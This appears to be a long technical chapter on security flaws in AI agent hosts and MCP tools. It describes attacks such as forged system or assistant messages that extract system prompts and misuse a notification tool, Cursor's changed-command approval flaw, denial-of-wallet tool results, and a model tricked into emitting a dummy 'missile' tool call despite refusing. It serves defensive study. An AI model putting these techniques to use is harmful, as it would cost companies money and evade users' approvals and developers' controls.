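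A developer should therefore put prices, limits and eligibility in code, and use written instructions for tone, explanations and judgement. Some decisions need both: if the shop wants its assistant to offer credit to customers with a reasonable complaint, the model can judge the complaint while the server caps the credit at, say, $20. The cap should apply to each customer's total over a period, because with a per-call cap the assistant could issue $20 repeatedly, just as it can look up three reservations one at a time.

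## Approvals, balances and chat histories that change after the check

A cap on a customer's total credit works only if the total doesn't change between the server's reading it and paying out. Programs often check a fact in one step and act on it in another, and the fact can change in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. If the result depends on the timing of two overlapping operations, they also call it a race.

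### Two withdrawals from one balance

Suppose Ana has $1,000 of credit at the imaginary shop, and a tool called `pay_out` sends credit to her bank account. The tool reads her balance, checks that it covers the request, sends the money and saves the new balance. Two calls for $600 arrive at almost the same moment:

| Step | Call A | Call B | Balance on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $1,000 | | $1,000 |
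| 2 | | Reads $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $600 is less than $1,000, so the check passes | $600 is less than $1,000, so the check passes | $1,000 |
| 4 | Pays $600 and saves $400 | | $400 |
| 5 | | Pays $600 and saves $400 | $400 |

Ana has received $1,200, and the record shows $400 when it should show minus $200. Each call subtracted $600 from the $1,000 it had read, so call B overwrote call A's $400 with another $400. If nobody notices, Ana can withdraw that $400 too.

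The server identified the caller correctly, and its code enforced the right rule. A request key that prevents repeated payments wouldn't help either, because these are two separate withdrawals with different keys.

A database lock prevents the error. The tool begins a transaction, which is a group of operations that the database completes together or not at all, and reads the balance like this:

```
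SELECT balance FROM credit WHERE customer_id = ? FOR UPDATE
```

The words `FOR UPDATE` lock Ana's row until the transaction ends. Call B waits at this line until call A has saved its result, then reads $400 and rejects the $600 payment. The tool must take the lock before it checks the balance, because a lock taken just before saving would let both calls check the old balance.

For a rule this simple, the developer can put the check and the change in one statement:

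```
UPDATE credit SET balance = balance - 600
WHERE customer_id = ? AND balance >= 600
```

The database handles the locking itself. The tool should send the money only if the statement changed a row, which can happen for only one of the two calls.

### Longer gaps between tool calls

In ordinary code, a check and the action that depends on it may be only milliseconds apart. The gap is much longer if a plugin offers `get_balance` and `pay_out` as separate tools and leaves the check to the model, which has to read the balance, compare it with the payment and write the next call. If the host also asks the user for approval, the gap lasts until the user answers.

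Parallel calls make overlaps more likely. Some models can write several tool calls in one reply, and a host may send them all at once. Ana's assistant could therefore cause the double payment even if no attacker timed the requests.

It is safer for `pay_out` to check the balance itself, under a short lock, even if the model has just called `get_balance`. A lock held from `get_balance` until `pay_out` would make other calls wait while the model worked, and the model might never make the call that releases it.

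In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for tasks in which data could change between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. Removing the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls left 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, looking for a later call that relied on something an earlier one had read. For example, an assistant might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it, although a colleague could have taken it in the meantime. They found a possible flaw of this kind in 56 of the 66 tasks.

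That count measures how common the pattern is, not how often an attacker could benefit from it. The researchers labelled a task as vulnerable if a change between the calls could invalidate the agent's assumption, and in some tasks the harm might be no worse than a double booking.

They tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
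| State integrity monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor stops the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
| Tool fusing | Replaces a risky pair of calls with one combined tool | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

With all three defences together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is puzzling because the researchers had manually judged 55 of the 66 plans to be vulnerable. It may include only the vulnerabilities that their monitor detected. The monitor probably performed poorly because it relied on the tools' descriptions and didn't consider what the user had asked for.

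Tool fusing looks like the most useful of the three. Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tool atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between its steps, but they still measured a gap of 0.07 seconds. Another program can change a balance in that time. Combining two calls in the host doesn't lock anything in the service behind them, so the service's developer still has to add a lock.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on this problem and describes *Mind the Gap* as the first dedicated study. The other paper found the same race in ten open-source agents that control web browsers, because a page can change after the agent has planned its next click. These agents can't lock somebody else's website, so their best option is probably to reread the relevant part of the page immediately before acting, which leaves less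 time for it to change.

### Cursor's approval of a changed command

An attacker doesn't need precise timing if a program stores the result of a check and relies on it indefinitely. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report for the security company Check Point, describes this flaw in the code editor Cursor.

Cursor read the launch entries for local MCP servers from a file in the project's folder. It asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, but it stored the approval under the entry's name alone. Developers often share a project through Git, so anyone with permission to change the project could exploit this:

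1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. The colleague downloads the change or reopens the project, and Cursor runs the new command without asking.

The researchers used this method to gain remote control of a test victim's machine. Cursor ran the command again whenever the victim opened the project, so the attacker would keep that access until somebody noticed the entry.

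Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), adds that an attacker could edit the file directly on the victim's machine. The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Only someone with access to the project or the machine could exploit it, but many projects have contributors who shouldn't be able to run programs on each other's computers. According to Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

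Cursor did not compare the command it was about to run with the one the user had approved. A host can store the approved entry, or a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. Before each launch, it can check the current entry against the stored copy or hash and ask the user to approve it again if it has changed.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. Cursor told OX Security in 2026 that its users must approve any edit to the settings file, but that protection was incomplete before version 1.3.

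The comparison covers only the text of the entry, so it doesn't detect changes to the program that the entry starts. The shop's entry runs `python shop_server.py`. If that file is in the shared project, an attacker can change it without changing the entry, and the approved command will run the attacker's code. A host could also store a hash of the program, but it would then have to ask users to approve every legitimate update, and users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

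### Chat histories supplied by the visitor's browser

A chat history can also contain the result of a check. Suppose the shop's assistant has to explain a cancellation fee before it cancels an order, and the only record that Ana agreed to the fee is a message in the history. If she can edit the history, she can add an agreement that never happened or a message in which the assistant waives the fee.

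*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found that many chatbots on public websites allowed this kind of edit. The study examined 17 plugins that website owners install to add a chatbot. These plugins extend a website rather than a model, and they act as the host by assembling the conversation and sending it to a model. Their code appeared on 10,417 websites in a copy of the web from August 2024. In a random sample of 200 of those websites, 125 had a chatbot that answered questions.

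A plugin has to supply the conversation history with each message the visitor sends. Some of the 17 stored it on a server or used the model provider's storage. Eight plugins, installed on about 8,000 websites, had the visitor's browser send the history with every new message. None of the eight checked whether the history was genuine, although a visitor can alter anything their browser sends.

Each message in the history has a role: system for the developer's instructions, assistant for the model's replies and user for the visitor's messages. Model providers train their models to give the most weight to system messages, which is one of the main defences against prompt injection. All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages, which let a visitor give the model instructions with the same authority as the developer's. The forged messages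 didn't appear in the plugins' own logs, so a website owner checking the logs would have found nothing unusual.

The researchers measured the effect on 300 live websites that used the most popular of the plugins. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A plain request succeeded on 1% of the websites, a request with a forged system message on 56%, and one with a forged assistant message on 55%. They obtained prompts from 219 of the 300 chatbots. About three quarters of the prompts were minor variations on standard templates, and few were valuable, so the test mainly shows how much control a forged message gave the visitor.

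Kaya and colleagues then built a copy of a typical chatbot to try more harmful attacks without affecting real companies. They ran each attack ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the average success rate when the system prompt told the chatbot to refuse tasks outside its role.

| Attacker's aim | Instructions in the visitor's own message | Instructions in a forged assistant message |
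|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 38% |
| Write program code for the visitor | 0% | 38% |
| Misuse a notification tool | 38% | 67% |

Only the five OpenAI models accepted additional system messages. On those models, forged system messages achieved the three aims in 60%, 62% and 40% of attempts, while the visitor's own messages never succeeded. The researchers report an overall three- to eightfold increase in the attacker's ability to cause unintended behaviour.

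The notification tool was supposed to alert staff in a particular Slack channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attack made it post a link the attacker chose to a channel that the whole organisation could read. Stricter system prompts didn't prevent this, and with some models the attack succeeded more often with the stricter prompts. As with the price of a trip, the developer can solve the problem more reliably by removing the channel argument and setting the channel in the plugin's code, where no message in the history can change it.

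These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more of the requests. But a forged assistant message can have the same text and role as a real one, so even a very good model may have no evidence that it is forged.

The most reliable repair is to store the history on the server and accept only the visitor's newest message. The server then has to check that the conversation belongs to that visitor. The researchers also suggest that plugins sign genuine messages with a key that only the server has. The signature should cover the whole history and an identifier for the conversation, because if each message were signed separately, a visitor could leave some out or insert one from another conversation. Even a signed history can be out of date. A customer could send back the version from before her refund and ask for the refund again, so the shop still has to record refunds in its database and check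 them there.

The researchers told the developers of all eight plugins about the flaw in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected websites, had moved the history to its server by December. The developer of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the flaw but said that some customers' workflows depended on changing messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six developers either didn't respond or hadn't fixed the flaw when the study appeared.

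### Handles in place of MCP sessions

The July 2026 version of MCP also moves state from the server's connection into the requests. Besides replacing session numbers with handles, it drops the opening messages in which a client and a remote server exchanged their versions and capabilities, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now carries that information.

This makes the protocol stateless, but the shop still has to store the basket behind a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model copies from one call to the next. The host also still keeps the conversation. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that old tool results can therefore continue to cost money.

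Alexander (2026) argues in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, that sessions were never a dependable place to store a basket. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a basket stored in the session was gone by the next call. Most desktop programs kept one session open until the user closed the program, so unrelated conversations shared a basket. Few developers seem to have relied on sessions for this purpose, since 2.5% of a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers stored application data under the session number.

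Handles also remove one kind of race. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) describes a server where one tool selects an environment, such as the live system or a test copy, and another reads the selected environment's logs. If two calls select different environments at about the same time, the log tool may read the wrong one. If the log tool takes the environment as an argument instead, each call determines which logs the server reads. A person who approves the call can also see which system it will affect.

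But handles make it easy for several agents to share a basket, which Alexander presents as an advantage. If two agents add items at the same moment and the server reads and saves the whole basket each time, one item can disappear, as the record of Ana's $600 withdrawal did. To prevent this, the server needs a lock for the basket too.

### Checking who owns a basket

A handle appears in the conversation, so it can end up in chat logs, in instructions to other agents or on somebody else's screen. Alexander acknowledges this but notes that session numbers had a similar weakness, because the official Python kit routed requests by session number without checking who had created the session. The table shows what happens if a server accepts a handle from anyone who has it. Ana's basket is `bsk_a1b2c3` and Ben's is `bsk_k7m2p9`.

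| Caller | Handle in the call | Server checks only that the basket exists | Server also checks the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | `bsk_a1b2c3` | Opens Ana's basket | Opens Ana's basket |
| Ben, who found the handle in a shared chat | `bsk_a1b2c3` | Lets Ben read and change Ana's basket | Refuses |
| Ana, whose assistant followed instructions in Ben's product review | `bsk_k7m2p9` | Puts Ana's purchases and delivery address in Ben's basket | Refuses |

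In the last row, Ben gets Ana's assistant to use his own handle, so he never needs to learn hers. An ownership check prevents this, but making handles harder to guess doesn't.

Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. The protocol recommends storing data under the key `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. If Ben sends the handle for Ana's basket, the server looks under Ben's ID and doesn't find it. This is the same fix as adding the customer number to the invoice query.

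A server without logins can't check who owns a handle, so Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 random bits, which are infeasible to guess. If the model miscopies one, it will almost certainly get an error rather than another customer's basket.

An ownership check doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong basket when Ana has several. Madabhushi suggests a tool that lists her baskets with names such as "Birthday gifts" and the number of items in each. The server should also include the basket's name in its reply after every change, so that Ana can notice a mistake before she pays.

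The ownership rule also applies to long-running jobs. A server can return a task handle for such a job, which the client uses to check progress. The maintainers removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to the right caller. Mindgard, a security company, reports that a proposal for these tasks required servers to tie each handle to its caller, but that the published version omits this requirement. Developers should still check that the caller owns the handle, since a finished task may contain private data.

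### Confirmations that no longer match

The new protocol passes another piece of state through the client. When a server stops partway through a call to ask for confirmation, it can attach a value called `requestState` that records its progress, and the client returns this value with the user's answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to ask the client questions this way instead of sending separate requests, as they did before.

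A caller can alter `requestState` just as a website's visitor could alter the chat history. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on the Model Context Protocol, the final specification requires servers to treat the value as if an attacker controlled it and to protect its integrity, for example with a signature. The example in the protocol's announcement of the release candidate contains the prompt "Delete 3 files?" and a value that is only an encoded list of three file names, with no signature. If a server trusted this value, a caller could replace the names after the user had agreed. The example is presumably simplified, but a developer who copied it would repeat the chatbot plugins' mistake.

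A signature proves that the server wrote the value, but not that the value is still correct. Suppose Ana's assistant asks her to confirm a basket containing a $40 teapot. While she reads the question, another agent adds a $60 kettle to the basket. If the checkout tool charges for whatever the basket contains when her answer arrives, she pays $100 after agreeing to $40.

To prevent this, the server should save the items and the total it showed her. When her answer arrives, it should lock the basket, compare the contents with the saved version and charge her only if they match. If they don't, it should ask her again, as Cursor now does when a command changes.

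## Running up the victim's bill through tool results

A conversation history can cost a company money even if nobody has forged any of it. Model providers charge for each token, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or writes. (These tokens are unrelated to login tokens.) The host resends the history with each call to the model, so the provider charges for old tool results every time. The stateless requests in the July 2026 version of MCP haven't changed this.

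Whoever runs a tool can therefore add to its users' bills by returning long results and giving the model reasons to keep calling the tool. This is a form of denial of wallet, an attack that makes the victim pay for computation until the money or the permitted budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues take the term from Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, who used it in 2021 for attacks on cloud services that charge by use. OWASP now covers such attacks under the broader heading of unbounded consumption.

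### Paying for the same result many times

Suppose the imaginary shop's assistant uses a supplier's plugin to look for a spare part. Its first input, which contains the instructions, tool descriptions and question, has P tokens, and every search returns T tokens. The second model call then has P + T tokens of input, the third has P + 2T, and so on. For N model calls, Zhang and colleagues give the total as:

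```
N × P + N × (N − 1) / 2 × T
```

The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which the host also sends again. If P is 2,000, T is 1,000 and the host calls the model 20 times, the input grows like this:

| Model call | Earlier results in the input | Input tokens | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
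| 20 | 19 | 21,000 | 230,000 |

The total is 115 times the token count of the first call. The plugin returned only 19,000 tokens, but the shop paid for 190,000 tokens of results because the host resent the earlier results with each new call. Doubling the number of calls to 40 would raise the total to 860,000 tokens, almost four times as much.

If the host kept only the latest result, the first call would have 2,000 tokens and the other 19 would have 3,000 each, for a total of 59,000. But the assistant could no longer compare a part from the second search with one from the seventh.

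### Six attacks through one tool

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls what one remote tool returns, either by running its server or by breaking into it. The victim's agent must already be able to call the tool. The attacker doesn't need a password, access to the victim's files or a view of the prompt. The user's task can be as ordinary as checking the weather.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a report on a data breach. The search tool replies that it has found 200 partial matches and that the list continues on page 2. This reply fits the schema and the topic, so the model asks for page 2, and the host sends page 1 to the model again along with it. The researchers tested six versions of the attack:

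| Attack | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| Direct | Long results with a reason to call again |
| Polymorphic | The same, but in changing formats and lengths, to evade filters that look for repetition |
| Cross-tool | A suggestion to check the result with another tool, which continues the chain |
| Stealth | Short, harmless-looking results at first and long ones later |
| Weaponised output | Requests for long analyses, because providers often charge more for the text a model writes |
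| Adaptive | Results that grow for as long as the agent keeps calling, but stay below the limit the attacker thinks is in force |

They ran 243 sessions, some with attacks and some with ordinary tasks, on models from six families. For each session, they divided the total input tokens by those of the first call. The highest multiple was 14,293. The table covers ordinary sessions and the four attacks they tested on every family.

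| Model family | Ordinary session, median | Direct attack, median | Highest in any of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 402 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 2,437 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 5,750 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 1,461 |

Ordinary sessions also have high multiples, so a multiple of 40 isn't evidence of an attack. The multiple depends heavily on the length of the first input. If the shop's first input had only 100 tokens, the 20 calls would use fewer tokens (192,000), but the multiple would rise from 115 to 1,920. The attack sessions in the study began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens, which probably explains part of the multiple of 14,293. An assistant whose standing instructions are long would have a smaller multiple for the same attack, even though its bill would be higher.

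Of the sessions with a list price, 69 were attacks and nine were ordinary. The attacks cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, while the ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average and at most $0.025. A company could easily overlook one such attack, but at these averages 1,000 attacks would cost $820, compared with $14 for 1,000 ordinary sessions.

The attacker raises the bill mainly by keeping the session going. All nine direct attacks on Llama ended within two turns and averaged a multiple of only 23, whereas the stealth attack averaged 386. A separate test on two other models compared attacks and ordinary tasks that each took four turns. The attacks cost between 12% less and 31% more than the ordinary tasks, which suggests that most of the added cost in longer sessions comes from the extra calls.

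### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The host can reduce the cost by not sending every old result in full. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling results on 12 tasks, using models from the providers Groq and Mistral. Each task had two versions. In one, each result repeated the facts found so far. In the other, each result contained a different fact that the model needed later.

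| Method | What the host sends from earlier results | Tasks completed when the model needed earlier facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The full text | At least 10 of 12 with each provider |
| Delete | A note of where each result came from | 2 of 12 with each provider |
| Compress | Short summaries of the facts | 10 of 12 with one provider, 11 of 12 with the other |

On the tasks whose results repeated the facts, keeping everything cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than deleting or compressing. That gap is much smaller than the one between 230,000 and 59,000 tokens in the shop example. The sessions in these tests were small, and keeping the full history typically added only about a hundredth of a cent. Providers also discount cached input, which is text they have recently processed. Mistral charged a tenth of the normal price for it. In another of the researchers' tests, caching halved the cost with Mistral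 but saved less than 1% with Groq.

Compression looks like the best of the three, but it may be harder to use outside the test. The host's code wrote the summaries without calling a model, so its developers had to choose in advance which facts to keep. That is feasible for a shopping task that always needs a part number, a price and a delivery date. For an open-ended research task, a model would probably have to write the summary, which requires another call and exposes that model to the attacker's text. Compression also doesn't limit how many calls the model makes or how much it writes.

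### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues therefore add four limits, which the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. The table gives their medium settings. They advise developers to consider their own tasks before copying these settings.

| What the host limits | Medium setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth is over 2,000 tokens |
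| Number of tool calls | 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls per turn and 15 in total |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed at strict, medium and loose settings. At medium settings, the growth limit nearly always reacted first, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions. A recorded attack can't adapt to a limit, so the researchers also built sequences that stayed below the growth limit. One of the other limits stopped each of these. In a live test of 25 attacks, the host stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider rejected the other two because the input was too large.

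The limit on tool calls caused much more trouble for legitimate work. In one test, it interrupted all 60 of the longer tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. After the researchers changed the limit to account for the growth of the history, it interrupted none of them, but the cost limit still stopped seven.

A fixed cost limit stops a long task that is making progress as readily as one that is stuck. The researchers tried a limit that rises as the agent makes progress. Each task had ten milestones that the host could verify itself, so a claim of success from the model or a tool didn't count. The limit started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. With this limit, a Mistral model completed 22 of 24 tasks. With a fixed limit of $0.10, it completed 13, and the limit cut off nine others.

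The average cost with the rising limit was $0.113, so many of these tasks needed only slightly more than the fixed limit allowed. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The advantage of the rising limit is that a session without progress can't spend much more than $0.10, whereas an attacker could spend the full $0.16 under the higher fixed limit. The test used only legitimate tasks, with the other three limits turned off, so it measured usefulness and not protection.

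The order of the runs also affected the result. With the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when it ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, probably because more of the input was then in the provider's cache and cost less. The gap between 13 and 22 might therefore be smaller in a system where much of the input is regularly cached.

Few developers seem to have built such limits into MCP servers. The researchers searched 3,830 public repositories of server and connection code and found a sign of at least one limit in 71 of them. But they argue that the host should enforce the limits, and this search doesn't show how many hosts do.

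### Multiples that don't compare

Other studies report much smaller multiples than 14,293, but they measured different things.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text that MCP servers show to a model so that it had to call the same tool several times and write a long, useless argument for each call. The server returned the real answer only at the end. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens, 658 times the 87 it wrote for the same queries with an unaltered server. In the abstract, the researchers call this an increase in cost, but the figure counts only output tokens, and a bill also includes input tokens.

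The ratio again depends on how many tokens the model writes without an attack. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, far more than Mistral Large, but its ratio was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298.

These tests ran in a simulator on the researchers' own machines. The attack also used 100 to 560 times as much energy and roughly halved the speed of other people's requests. The agents still completed most tasks, so a user would have had little reason to complain. Safety models that read the whole session flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because they look for harmful content and a long list of filler isn't harmful. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use all that the caps allowed.

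Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Their malicious skill, a package of instructions and code that a user installs, presented pointless steps as a check required by a data provider. Total input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of a normal request, depending on the model and the length of the filler. Zhang and colleagues cite a multiple of 6 to 7 from an earlier version of the work.

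The multiples are lower partly because a normal OpenClaw request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash also wrote short scripts to produce the filler, which saved output tokens, but they still had to read the history again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most input in the hardest version, about 310,000 tokens, and failed to return the expected answer. At list prices that request cost $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a normal one. The actual bills were probably lower, because most of the input came from the cache and the researchers didn't include the cache discount in their estimates.

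*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied MCP tools that make a model loop. Zhang and colleagues report the paper's highest multiple as 142 but don't give the baseline.

| Study | Highest multiple | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Input tokens in a session | The first call of the same session |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens per query | The same queries with an honest server |
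| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Tokens | Not given in Zhang and colleagues' summary |
| Dong and colleagues | 16.4 | Input tokens per request | A normal request to the same assistant |

This table doesn't show that one attack is 20 times worse than another. The *Clawdrain* figure is probably the best guide to what a user of a real assistant would notice, although it covers only one product and three models.

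### Running out of memory, disk space or processes

An agent can also exhaust the resources of the computer it runs on. A tool that downloads files can fill the disk, and one that starts programs can use up the memory or reach the operating system's limit on processes. The service then stops for everyone who uses that machine, even if the bill from the model provider stays small.

Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, attribute such failures to agents that lack comprehensive control over the resources they use. Their tool, AgentDoS, searches for these flaws by fuzzing, which is running a program with many generated inputs and using its behaviour to choose the next ones. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Those 20 may not be typical, but the result suggests that many developers have not set basic limits on resource use.

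A token budget doesn't prevent this, because a single short tool call can start a very large download. The developer has to limit file sizes, running time, memory and the number of processes separately, preferably in the operating system or container so the limits still apply if the tool's code is faulty.

### A test of bounded autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine several of these measures in one defence. It works in four steps:

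1. The host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. It considers a subtask finished only after checking the result itself, for example in the shop's order records. It then replaces the old conversation with a short summary.
2. Each subtask receives one token budget, based on how much similar work used in the past. Starting again or renaming the subtask doesn't bring a new budget.
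3. Every model call passes through a gateway that reserves the largest amount the call could use, then records what it actually used. The gateway also limits the number, length and running time of tool calls.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can try to rescue it with a separate reserve of 10% of the total. The whole task gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the reserve.

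If the host checks the limit only after a call, the money is already spent. Reserving tokens before the call avoids this. It also stops two simultaneous calls from spending the same tokens, just as the two withdrawals spent the same money from Ana's balance.

The researchers tested the defence on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no protection. The table shows the results for a Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack.

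| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | With the defence | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| One very long result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with it |
| Long text added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| Up to four false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

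The defence reduced total token consumption by 76.9%, 22.5% and 5.1% in the three attacks. The last figure understates its effect, because the third attack, false errors, added only about 39,000 tokens. Of the tokens each attack added, the defence removed roughly 96%, 65% and 29%.

The defence was less successful at keeping the agent working. When the attacker repeatedly added long text to the history, the protected agent completed 43% of its tasks and the unprotected agent completed 57%. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 76%. The defence therefore saved money but helped the attacker interrupt the service, which may have been the attacker's aim. Removing the rescue attempts reduced the protected agent's completion rate across all intensities of this attack from 58% to 21%.

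Chen and colleagues didn't compare their system with simpler limits. A limit on the length of tool results would probably have stopped most of the damage from the result containing 512 kilobytes of repeated text. They also fixed their attacks in advance, so the attacks didn't adapt to the budget.

The design depends on an uncompromised host and gateway, accurate token counts from the provider, and a trusted record against which the host can check each subtask. An online shop has such a record for refunds and deliveries, but a personal assistant researching a holiday does not, so its developer may have to set fixed limits and require the user's approval to exceed them.

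### Loops without an attacker

Agents also exceed their budgets by accident. Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed reports of this from 2023 to 2026, in 21 projects, and sorts them into eight groups by the mechanism that failed. It lists another 47 entries as supplementary evidence. Two people classified the reports independently and agreed closely, so the categories seem reliable. The catalogue can't show how often overruns happen, because it leaves out sessions that stayed within budget and overruns that nobody reported.

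Some of the failures occur when an agent delegates work to others. Suppose an agent has $1 to spend and asks two others for help. If it gives each of them a copy of its budget, they can spend $2 in total without either exceeding its limit. Khan proposes a library for the programming language Rust that lets a program hand over a budget but not duplicate it. The first agent would have to divide its dollar, for example into two budgets of 50 cents.

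*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports similar accidents in agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. Some got into long conversations that consumed resources. They also readily started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests, so a short task could run indefinitely.

A company can't reliably tell an accident from an attack by looking at its bill, because a faulty search tool that always offers another page increases the bill in the same way as a malicious one. The same limits stop both, but a developer can repair a faulty tool, while the company should disconnect a malicious one and check what else it returned. For either response, the company needs a record of how many tokens each tool added to the history, not just the total for each session.

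Unlike an accidental loop, an attacker can adapt to a limit. If every session may cost $0.10, a malicious tool can stay just below that amount each time. OpenClaw can run skills on a schedule, though Dong and colleagues turned this feature off for safety in their main tests. A skill that ran every minute and cost $0.10 each time would cost $144 a day without exceeding its session limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limits at several levels. The provider caps the whole account, the company sets a budget for each application and workflow, and users can set lower limits for their own tasks. The strictest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level than their own.

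## How common each kind of flaw is

Most of the researchers in the earlier cases looked for one kind of flaw and found it, so their results can't show which kinds are common. Several studies from 2026 count flaws across many plugins or published reports, but they disagree about which kind is most common, mainly because they count different things.

### Testing a tool against its own description

The most detailed count comes from Ananto and colleagues, who built a fuzzer called ToFu and tested MCP servers with it. An ordinary fuzzer reports a bug when a program crashes, but a plugin that returns a forbidden file doesn't crash, so a fuzzer for plugins needs a specification of what each tool should refuse. ToFu derives this from the description that the developer wrote for the model.

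One of the tools takes a screenshot of a web page. Its schema requires the address to be a string, and the server checks only that the string is a valid address. But an address can also refer to a file on the server's own disk, and only the word "webpage" in the description implies that the tool should refuse it. ToFu tests a tool like this in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the description and schema and picks relevant checks from a collection of 74. It also decides whether the tool should answer a bad value with an error, with something harmless such as an empty list, or normally.
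2. The model writes about 11 test calls aimed at those checks.
3. The fuzzer varies the calls for 60 seconds while keeping to the schema.
4. Ordinary code decides whether a call broke a rule. If the server is written in Python, this code can observe which files the tool opens and which machines it contacts. For JavaScript servers it has to rely mostly on the input and the tool's reply.

The screenshot tool returned a picture of a file on the server's disk. When the researchers repeated the test by hand with a folder's address, they got a picture of the folder's contents.

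ToFu treats every argument as if an attacker had chosen it. The researchers justify this by showing that a host will carry out a call the model has merely repeated. In the published example, they gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, two dummy tools with alarming names, including one for launching missiles. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to decline dangerous requests, then asked it to repeat text formatted as a call to the missile tool.

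The model refused at first but printed the text in its refusal. The host didn't treat this as a tool call. The researchers then described the request as hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text. This time the host recognised the output as a tool call and ran it with the distance the researchers had specified. The model refused again after the tool had run.

This example is one conversation with an old model, and a newer model might not repeat the text. The attacker was also the user, so the attack didn't need indirect injection. But the host couldn't distinguish a call the model chose to make from one it copied, so plugin developers can't assume that the model considered the arguments.

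### From 508 candidates to 253 bugs

The researchers started with a public list of 13,875 MCP servers. They kept projects in Python or JavaScript that had at least ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and found 1,404 that offered at least one tool. They managed to install and start 482 of these. The sample is the 273 of those servers on which at least one tool successfully completed a test call.

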